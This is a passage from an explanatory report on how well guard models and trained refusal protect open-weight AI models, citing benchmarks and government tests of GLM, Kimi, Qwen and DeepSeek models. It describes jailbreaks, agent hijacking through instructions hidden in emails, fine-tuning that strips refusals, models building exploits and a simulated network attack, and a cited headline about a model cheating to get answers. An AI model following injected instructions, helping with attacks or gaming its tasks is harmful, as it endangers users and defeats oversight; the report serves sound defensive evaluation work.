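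On simpler tests, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 score of 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set. On ToxicChat, the 120b version scored 79.3 and the 20b version 79.9. Qwen3Guard-8B is smaller and doesn't write out its reasoning, but in loose mode it scores about the same, with 81.3 on the moderation set and 82.8 on ToxicChat. The comparison is rough because OpenAI wrote its own policies for these tests. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on enough labelled samples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard.

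### An outside comparison

*TRACE*, by researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, tested 18 guard models. Four small models, two of them edited to stop refusing, responded to 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. The guard models then judged the prompts, the reasoning and the final answers separately. The table shows some of their F1 scores.

| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
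|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (8B) | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |

This ranking broadly agrees with Alibaba's. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard score close to each other on prompts, the Llama Guard models score well below them, and Llama Guard 4 does worse on text than the previous version. Because 57 percent of the prompts are harmful, a program that flagged every prompt would score 73, and Llama Guard 4 scores lower than that. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard both err mostly by labeling harmful texts safe.

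Most of the guard models perform worst on reasoning text. Qwen3Guard scores almost 13 points lower on reasoning than on prompts, while YuFeng-XGuard scores only 4 points lower. This matters for anyone running a model such as R1, whose reasoning may be visible to users.

The labels in *TRACE* come from a vote among three Chinese models, one of them Alibaba's, so they also reflect a particular view of what is harmful. The harmful prompts come from a public collection called S-Eval. Several of the people who built it also worked on YuFeng-XGuard, and that overlap may have helped YuFeng-XGuard's scores. The safe prompts come from real conversations instead, so a guard model could sometimes separate the two groups by style alone.

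### Prompts that no public test contains

Text from public test sets may end up in a guard model's training data. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish guard model, reports that 899 of the 900 examples in a public Polish test were already in the model's training data. The paper excludes that test from its results, but a developer who hadn't checked for overlap would have published a high score that meant nothing.

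*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0 percent, but only 33.8 percent on the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1 to 24.8 percent. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, from 56.2 to 49.7 percent, and was more accurate than Qwen3Guard on the new prompts.

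The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because only 10 of the new prompts were harmless, compared with about 500 of the public ones. But based on Young's totals, Qwen3Guard caught about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts and at most 36 percent of the harmful new ones, so the mix of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't explain the gap.

It is unclear whether memorised test questions explain why Qwen3Guard did worse on Young's new prompts. Guard models miss disguised harmful requests more often than plain ones, and most of the new prompts were disguised. Those prompts might have been just as hard for Qwen3Guard even if they had been public for years. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. A cleaner test would use new prompts that are as plain as the old ones.

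Differences in rules also affect this test. Young counted about 700 prompts from two public collections of jailbreaks as harmful. Qwen3Guard has a category for jailbreaks and Llama Guard doesn't, which may be one reason why Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 21.8 percent of all harmful prompts and Qwen3Guard caught 82.0 percent. Young's counts also contain a small error, since the listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts but the reported total is 1,445. The difference between 90 and 36 percent is too large for this to matter much, but smaller differences between guard models deserve less weight.

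A guard model can also miss a plainly worded request on a subject that its training left out. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the Chinese security company Sangfor. A bank using Sangfor's guard model noticed that the model was letting through requests for help with gambling, a subject it had not been trained on.

Sangfor's staff used to need a few days to a couple of weeks to find such a gap, label new examples and retrain the model. An automated system now does most of this in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells, but they suggest that a guard model's reliability depends partly on someone continuing to monitor its traffic, which the original developer can't do for a copy on someone else's machine.

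### Less common languages

A guard model's reliability can depend on the language of the prompt. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) reports F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 on 100 plainly harmful prompts translated into several languages. The scores correspond to the 1-billion-parameter version catching 98 of the prompts in English but only 61 in Bengali. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 98 in English and 91 in Bengali. A deployer who picks the smaller version to save memory may catch about as many harmful prompts in English but far fewer in other languages.

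The choice of mode also matters more outside English. In the Qwen Team's tests on multilingual prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B scores 92.1 in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode for English. Across 30 less widely used languages, the averages are 83.9 and 43.9. If a deployer chooses loose mode after testing it in English, the filter could miss a large share of what it should catch in those languages.

Translated tests can't show whether a guard model understands local customs, so *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts written or corrected by native speakers from seven Southeast Asian countries. It rates each guard model by the area under its precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model's scores separate harmful from harmless text across all thresholds. On general subjects, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 94.1 in English and 90.6 in the region's languages, while Llama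 Guard 4 fell from 92.6 to 84.6. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages.

Scores were much lower on prompts about things people should not do in a particular country, such as requests for an article that encourages readers to break a local taboo. Qwen3Guard scored 55.0 on these in English and 45.9 in the local languages, so knowing the language doesn't solve the problem. Part of the drop, though, is because this set contains fewer clearly harmful prompts, which lowers the score of even an equally good guard model.

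On the same prompts, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of the harmless ones in English and 44.4 percent after translation. For the Singaporean prompts in Tamil, the rate was 90.2 percent. Tasawong and colleagues counted a prompt as harmless when their annotators couldn't agree on it, so some of these flags are defensible. For example, the annotators disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe.

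The three guard models that Tasawong and colleagues examined usually rated disputed text as clearly safe or clearly harmful. Ideally, such text would get a middling score, so that software could send it to a person. With these models, a deployer can't find the doubtful cases just by looking for scores near the middle.

Adjusting the threshold can still improve a guard model's results. Llama Guard 3 8B had its best F1 scores at a threshold of about 0.1, far below the usual 0.5. The Llama Guard models tend to miss harmful text, so some of their poor results elsewhere may come from a threshold that was too high, which a deployer could lower.

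More local training data might also help. *SEA-Guard* (2026) argues that machine translation, which the Qwen Team used for some of its training data, works badly for many Southeast Asian languages and leaves out sensitive local topics. The paper presents a guard model trained instead on material about local culture in eight languages.

OpenAI published results for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but they come from exam questions that the model answered as a chatbot. OpenAI says these results don't directly measure how well the model classifies text in those languages.

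### False alarms

How often a guard model blocks harmless text depends mostly on how much that text resembles harmful text. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on ordinary questions about mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and on a chatbot's answers to them. The model flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of each.

Guard models flag harmless prompts more often when the prompts contain more suspicious phrases. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used harmless prompts containing one, two or three phrases that are common in attempts to override a model's instructions. Going from one phrase to three raised the share of prompts flagged from zero to 3.5 percent for Qwen3Guard, from zero to 2.7 percent for Llama Guard 4, and from 1.8 to 10.6 percent for IBM's Granite Guardian. Each group had only about 113 prompts, so Qwen3Guard's 3.5 percent represents four mistakes.

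Other tests found much higher false-alarm rates. In *Exstill* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 percent of a set of seemingly harmless prompts. The developers of a competing guard model ran this test, and their model flagged 9.8 percent. They had an interest in choosing prompts that suited it, but the result shows that two guard models with almost the same F1 score on harmful content can differ more than twofold in false alarms.

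A deployer can use Young's figures to weigh mistaken blocks against missed harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B wrongly flagged 8.8 percent of the harmless prompts, most of them from ordinary conversations with a chatbot, and Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 2.7 percent. On a service with 100,000 harmless messages a day, those rates would mean 8,800 and 2,700 mistaken blocks. But Llama Guard also missed many harmful prompts in the same test. A bank might accept those misses for a chatbot that only answers questions about accounts, while a service for teenagers probably shouldn't.

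## How much do the downloaded weights refuse on their own?

When someone runs a model without a guard model, only trained refusal can stop a harmful answer. How well it works depends on what the person is willing to do. They can ask plainly for a phishing email, disguise the request with a jailbreak, or alter the weights so the model no longer refuses.

Much of the evidence about Chinese models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its most detailed published test of refusals is in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding a filter, so the refusals it counted came from the weights. It warns that tests through Z.ai's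 API could give different results, especially on safeguards.

### Plain requests

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, such as writing attack code, sabotage and getting past security software. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because security staff often need the same technical help for legitimate work. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests.

Other tests of plain requests give mixed results. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request from Struppek and colleagues, though they used an API that may have had a filter. Without a filter, the older R1 gave unsafe answers to a quarter of DeepSeek's own plain questions.

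With only 30 requests, each one changes the refusal rate by more than 3 percentage points. A model that helps with a tenth of such requests would still have about a 4 percent chance of refusing all 30. The test can therefore distinguish a model that usually refuses from one that usually helps, but it can't reliably separate models with similar refusal rates.

GLM-5.2 refused less often when CAISI asked sensitive biology questions. It answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models in the test but many more than the American ones. CAISI ran all the Chinese models from their weights without a filter, so the difference among them must come from the models themselves, most likely from their training.

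The gap with the American models is harder to interpret because CAISI tested those models through their makers' services, with the filters on, including any special classifiers for biology. They might refuse more because of better training, because a filter caught the question, or both. CAISI also scored the biology answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so some of GLM-5.2's detailed answers may have been wrong.

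### Requests that don't mention an attack

People with bad intentions don't have to state them, and CAISI tested this case using ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark is based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't.

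CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten of these tasks, with up to 300 turns for each, and the model never refused. It would decline to help someone who announced a plan to break into a computer, but it would write the attack code for someone who just asked for working code. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request isn't "overtly malicious".

This isn't clearly a mistake in Z.ai's training. People who defend software also write exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is, and a model that refused every exploit request would be much less useful to them. A host can partly solve this problem by checking who its customers are. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive exploit features of its next version, GLM-5.3, to approved security partners. Downloaded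 weights can't be used to verify who is making a request, so they can't distinguish a security engineer from a thief who sends the same text.

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model its initial access.

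The two institutes don't say how they accessed Kimi K3, only that its "hosting setup" limited which tests they ran. They published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so they may have used Moonshot's own service, which can block requests with a filter.

How the testers accessed Kimi K3 matters less for this result than it usually does, because a hosted service can help only if the model writes the answer and any filter lets it through. So the model's own training did not prevent the work. The same should be true of the downloaded weights, provided Moonshot released the version that the institutes tested.

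### GLM-5.3 and its missing layers

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to their knowledge this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

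According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the refusal training is included in the downloaded weights.

The security company Irregular later tested the officially released weights on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once. In those three, it moved between machines on a simulated network and wrote tools to extract the target data. Irregular had not seen a stronger result from an open-weight model. Nothing Z.ai did during the two-week delay made the model refuse this kind of task.

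Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against "safeguarded" Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has reasons to prefer closed models. The word "safeguarded" suggests that Claude's external classifiers were on. If so, the comparison is weak evidence of how well Anthropic trains refusal. But Irregular's result supports the finding about GLM-5.3.

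A model's willingness to help matters more as it becomes more capable. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on both GLM models (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37 points out of 16, and GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level, at which an exploit takes control of what the program does next, on 8 of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.2 never reached it. The institute notes that it tested the V8 JavaScript engine alone, without a real browser's other protections, and that the models may have seen these known flaws in training.

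The Japanese test also shows how easily a technical problem can make a model seem harmless, or seem to be quietly declining the work. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points. The institute's staff read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted any code for scoring. They changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34.

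CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI measured about 9.8 points on ExploitBench, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one attempt. As of early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI's work includes no later assessment of a Chinese model.

### Jailbreaks

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The most secure DeepSeek model was R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that it answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

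According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the vendors' APIs. It could do that with DeepSeek's models, so the 94 percent figure applies to the downloaded weights. But it can hardly have done so with OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Opus 4, whose weights aren't public. In its 2026 assessment, CAISI says it reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. If it did the same in 2025, filters may account for part of the gap between 94 and 8 percent.

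The best available check on this is OpenAI's gpt-oss, the one open-weight model among the four American ones. NIST's announcement gives only the combined figure of 8 percent. If that is a simple average of the four models, gpt-oss answered at most 32 percent of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. TechRepublic gives a range of 5 to 12 percent for the American models. If that range covers each model separately, gpt-oss answered at most 12 percent.

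Either figure is far below 94 percent. If CAISI ran gpt-oss without a filter, as it did DeepSeek's models, then OpenAI had trained an open model to resist a jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek's almost every time, and R1-0528's weakness was not an unavoidable result of releasing weights.

Testers outside the US government also found R1's refusals very weak. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1 and that it blocked none of them. DeepSeek's own figure for R1 without its filter is 85.9 percent unsafe answers, only a little lower than the 100 percent in that test.

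GLM-5.2 did much better a year later. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and used the most effective one. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 fully complied with only a small share of the 30 malicious cyber requests. CAISI calls it "potentially more robust" to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested.

The jailbreaks also tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less useful. CAISI listed the keywords that a detailed answer to each request would contain and measured how many appeared. Under the best jailbreak, GLM-5.2's answers usually contained fewer of these keywords than they did without one. A jailbreak may ask for a strange format or a fictional character, and a model can comply without supplying much information. So the share of requests "answered", such as the 94 percent for R1-0528, can overstate how much help an attacker received.

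A determined attacker would probably do better against GLM-5.2 than CAISI did, for two reasons. CAISI chose one jailbreak per model and applied it to every request, while an attacker can try every jailbreak on the one request they care about. The jailbreaks were also public, so Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to recognise them. When Struppek and colleagues used adversarial prompting against V4-Pro, the model refused almost nothing.

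### What readers can check in CAISI's tests

CAISI is not a neutral party, because it is part of a government that wants to sell American AI and so has an interest in finding that Chinese models are unsafe. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models. In the 2025 announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

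The 2026 assessment lists the source of the weights, the compressed version that CAISI ran, the hardware and the number of jailbreaks. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark scores to check that it had set the model up correctly, which guards against the kind of problem the Japanese institute had. Anyone with enough computing power could download GLM-5.2 and repeat the ExploitBench tasks.

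They couldn't repeat the tests with malicious requests because CAISI keeps those requests private. This keeps the requests out of models' training data, but readers have to trust CAISI that the requests were fair, and trust the other AI models it used to grade the answers.

The choice of what to compare probably deserves more attention than any hidden bias in the requests. CAISI compared American services with their filters on to Chinese weights with no filter. It says it wanted to match what the public gets in each case, and this is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to pay for an American service or run Chinese weights itself. The comparison doesn't show which developer trains refusal better. It also doesn't show how safe Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service is, because CAISI didn't test those.

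CAISI has also reported a result favorable to a Chinese company, GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks, and its worst result for DeepSeek agrees with the result DeepSeek reported itself.

### Altered weights

All of these tests used models with their trained refusal intact, but a person who has the weights can remove it. A model that refuses 29 of 30 malicious requests as released may refuse none of them once altered. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound because, it says, anyone who hosts an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards "regardless of their robustness".

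AISI notes that people can redistribute copies of open weights and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. One skilled person can therefore remove a model's refusals and publish the result, and anyone who downloads it can misuse it without knowing how to alter a model. For a determined attacker, it may then make little difference whether the original model resists jailbreaks.

People also have legitimate reasons to use these models, such as producing harmful text to test guard models, so the existence of an altered copy doesn't show that its users want to do harm.

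A developer can't recall or patch released copies, so AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities. Z.ai's two-week delay was important because the company had to find any gap in GLM-5.3's training before the release for the fix to reach every copy.

The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers who installed open-weight models in cloud accounts they had broken into. No AI company watches the attacker's prompts in that setup, and the account's owner pays for the computing.

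### Whom trained refusal still protects

Only someone who controls the weights can alter them. If a school builds a homework helper from GLM-5.2 and adds no filter, its pupils can type whatever they like but can't retrain the model. Trained refusal is the only protection against harmful requests, and a pupil would need a working jailbreak to get past it. The same is true at any company that hosts open weights for its users without a filter.

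Most people who run a model themselves probably never alter it, because it already does what they want, such as writing code or summarising documents. Someone who asks for a phishing email out of curiosity or anger may well give up after a refusal, and someone who asks a dangerous question without realising it's dangerous may get a warning. Neither is trying to defeat the model's training, so CAISI's results for plain requests are a better guide to their experience than its warning about altered weights.

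Nobody can change a downloaded copy from outside, so its protections also can't get worse without the owner's knowledge. AISI lists this among the benefits of open weights, since a provider can't change or withdraw a model people already depend on. A company that has tested how its copy handles dangerous requests can rely on the results as long as it keeps the same files and settings. On a hosted service, the provider may replace the model a few weeks after a customer tests it.

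A model's ability to reject bad instructions can also protect the person who runs it. People increasingly use models as agents that read email and documents and act on their own. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. CAISI calls this agent hijacking. In the 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

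CAISI repeated this kind of test on GLM-5.2 in 2026. It put attacks into emails, calendar events and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that kept writing new attacks and testing them on the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The owner of an agent has no reason to remove this resistance, so an attacker trying to hijack the agent faces the model as its developer trained it.

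## Can more of the protection be put into the weights before release?

To make downloaded copies of a model safer without a filter, a developer has to change the weights before publishing them. One way is to train the chatbot with reinforcement learning, using a guard model's judgments of its practice answers as the reward. The chatbot learns to write answers the guard model accepts, and it retains this training when people download it without the guard model.

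### A guard model as the teacher

The Qwen Team tried to put more protection into the weights of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba chatbot that can either answer directly or reason first. They trained it with feedback from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. They called the resulting model Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.

The practice prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, some plain and some disguised. Qwen3-4B answered each prompt eight times, and the team dropped every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more probable, so the model learns little when every answer gets the same verdict. Dropping these prompts left about 13,700 examples for training with reasoning and 6,700 for training without it. It also removed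 the jailbreaks that had worked every time, the ones a developer would most like to fix.

The team tested two reward formulas. In both, x is the prompt, t is the chatbot's reasoning and y is its final answer. The guard-only reward is:

r(x, t, y) = 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both t and y "safe", and 0 otherwise

A "controversial" label earns 0, just like "unsafe". The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is useful, and a refusal is almost always safe, so a chatbot can earn close to the maximum by refusing everything.

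The hybrid reward adds W(x, y), a helpfulness score from another model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

- If t or y is unsafe, r = min(−10, W(x, y)).
- If y is a refusal, r = min(−5, W(x, y)).
- Otherwise, r = W(x, y).

Here "min" means the lower of the two numbers, so an unsafe response earns at most −10 and a refusal at most −5. Suppose someone asks for a phishing email, and WorldPM gives a convincing email 4 points, a curt refusal 1 point, and an explanation of how to recognise such emails 2 points. The rewards would be −10, −5 and 2. The chatbot learns to refuse rather than write the phishing email, and to give a useful, harmless answer where it can.

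The formula checks for unsafe text first, so if the chatbot drafts the phishing email in its reasoning and then refuses in its final answer, it still scores −10 at most. This is useful for a downloadable model because people who run the weights themselves can usually read the reasoning.

The Qwen Team doesn't say how the hybrid reward treats controversial text. If only the "unsafe" label triggers the −10 limit, the hybrid reward is more lenient than the guard-only one, which could explain part of the difference in their results.

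### What the two rewards produced

The team tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak's evaluation set. A model trained to get good ratings from Qwen3Guard would do well if Qwen3Guard also judged the test, so the team used two other judges, WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B. The table gives the results in percent. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

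| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, original | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 19.1 | 41.7 |
| Direct answers, guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 19.5 | 42.0 |
| Direct answers, hybrid reward | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning first, original | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 65.6 | 55.9 |
| Reasoning first, guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 66.3 | 53.1 |
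| Reasoning first, hybrid reward | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 63.5 | 51.2 |

Training with the guard-only reward made the chatbot perfectly safe by WildGuard's count, but nearly useless. The Qwen Team doesn't say which prompts the refusal rate covers. If it covers all 2,210, the chatbot must have refused at least 134 of the 210 harmless prompts when answering directly.

The hybrid reward did much better. WildGuard rated 98.1 percent of direct answers safe, and the chatbot refused less often than before training. But Qwen3-235B rated only 86.5 percent of the same answers safe. The two judges also disagreed about the original model, so the size of the improvement is more certain than the final level of safety.

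With the hybrid reward, the chatbot's AIME mathematics scores fell by only about 1 and 2 points, each less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. The largest drop was 4.7 points on GPQA, a science test, with reasoning. On Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, its win rate rose slightly in both modes.

With the CARE retry system, the original Qwen3-4B scored 85.7 percent when answering directly and 72.0 percent when reasoning first, as judged by Qwen3-235B. The hybrid-trained model scored 86.5 and 83.4 percent with no filter. By this rough comparison, training gave a small model about as much protection on this kind of prompt as the filter did, and a host could also use both.

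The training and test prompts came from the same collection, however. Jailbreaks in a different style would be a harder test.

### Safer copies of R1

Other developers can also retrain a published model to be safer. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom did this for R1 and its six "distilled" models in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. DeepSeek had made the distilled models by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on examples from R1, which improved their reasoning but often weakened their handling of risky subjects. After distillation, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at recognising discrimination fell from 61.5 to 36.1 percent.

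The China Unicom team fine-tuned all the weights of each model on about 50,000 examples, without using a guard model or a reward. Some examples covered subjects such as discrimination and rights violations. The rest showed step-by-step reasoning, which the team included to keep the models from getting worse at it. The table shows averages across all seven models, in percent, on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese safety test.

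| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about risky content | 73.6 | 84.4 |
| Risky questions refused | 60.5 | 68.9 |
| Risky questions answered responsibly, with positive guidance | 53.0 | 67.7 |
| Harmful answers | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The paper's text reports that refusals rose by 18.39 points, but the rise calculated from its own averages is 8.39. R1 improved the most, by 13.4 points, which would bring it to about 81 percent. Its refusals of questions about discrimination, where it had been especially weak, rose by 28.9 points, to roughly 61 percent.

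The loss in capability was again small. R1's score on GPQA fell by 1.8 points, while one of the distilled models gained 5.0. Scores on a coding test fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

CHiSafetyBench covers 31 kinds of risk in the same five areas as China's 2025 standard for AI services, so part of the improvement is better compliance with Chinese content rules. R1's largest gain on the multiple-choice questions, 72 points, was in recognising incitement to separatism. Zhang and colleagues report no jailbreak results for the retrained models, though R1 was weakest against jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own tests. Someone choosing between R1 and the safer copy, which China Unicom has published, would still have to test both against jailbreaks.

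### Why better refusal isn't permanent

China Unicom changed how R1 responds using only the published weights and some training examples. Someone who wants R1 to refuse less can use the same procedure with examples that pair harmful requests with helpful answers.

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL's training made harmful answers less probable, but it didn't erase the information about fraud or explosives from the model's weights. A model that can explain the warning signs of a phishing email also contains roughly the information needed to write one. Further training can make harmful answers probable again.

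Better refusal therefore does little against people who change the weights. To protect against them, a developer needs either refusals that survive retraining or a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

### Training against tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to train protection that survives fine-tuning. Their method, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful material, measures how much of the protection remains, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. A second objective preserves the model's ordinary abilities. They report that the protection held for hundreds of fine-tuning steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights).

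Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that defences of this kind can look much stronger than they are. Fairly small changes in how the attacker fine-tunes the model could defeat a defence that had passed its developers' tests. Developers can simulate only some attacks before release, and an attacker can then try different data and settings until something works, because no host is there to notice the attempts.

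### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) took the other approach in *Deep Ignorance*, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous collection of text. If that text contains nothing about making biological weapons, someone who removes the model's refusals should get much less help making such weapons.

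To test this, the team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data. The filter used a list of terms to find documents that might concern biological threats, then a classifier to decide which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

The models trained on filtered data knew much less about biological threats, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on text about such threats, as an attacker might, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. Those methods, the team reports, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

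That is a much higher barrier than refusal, because the attacker has to teach the model a subject instead of just training it to stop refusing. But a group with enough text, expertise and computing power could still overcome it by training for longer than the researchers did.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt, for example from a search tool. Someone who has the relevant papers could paste them in and ask for an explanation. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for, and it protects less well when the model is an agent with internet access.

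A developer also has to decide before pretraining, the most expensive stage, what to remove. The method can't help with R1, V4-Pro or any other model whose weights are already public. These experiments used fairly small models and covered one subject, in which the danger depends heavily on specialised knowledge.

Hacking ability may be harder to keep out of a model by changing its pretraining data. Z.ai says in its model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows pretraining. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, which tests building working exploits, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4 percent. Any change to the pretraining data that prevented this increase would also have changed GLM-5.2.

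Accounts differ on how deliberate the increase was. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. KrASIA reports that the abilities appeared as Z.ai trained the model on longer and more varied software tasks. Both accounts can be true. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, says Z.ai meant to improve the model at finding flaws but didn't intend its score at exploiting them to more than double. Z.ai writes in its model card that this ability "developed faster than we expected".

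A developer could leave security exercises out of post-training. But programmers routinely find bugs and work out how programs fail, so a model that is good at coding will probably learn some security skills anyway. Removing enough training to prevent this could ruin the coding ability that most users want.

### The two weeks before GLM-5.3's release

A developer that can't make protection permanent can still test a model before releasing weights it can't recall. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to do this. It offered the model through its own API from 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported the next day.

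Z.ai has said little publicly about those two weeks. The company had promised to test and strengthen its controls, but the release statement quoted by IT之家 mentions only a comprehensive safety evaluation. The model card mentions neither the delay nor any safeguards. DeepLearning.AI adds that vetted security partners took part, but gives no results. These accounts therefore don't show whether the published weights differ from the version Z.ai had been running since 14 August.

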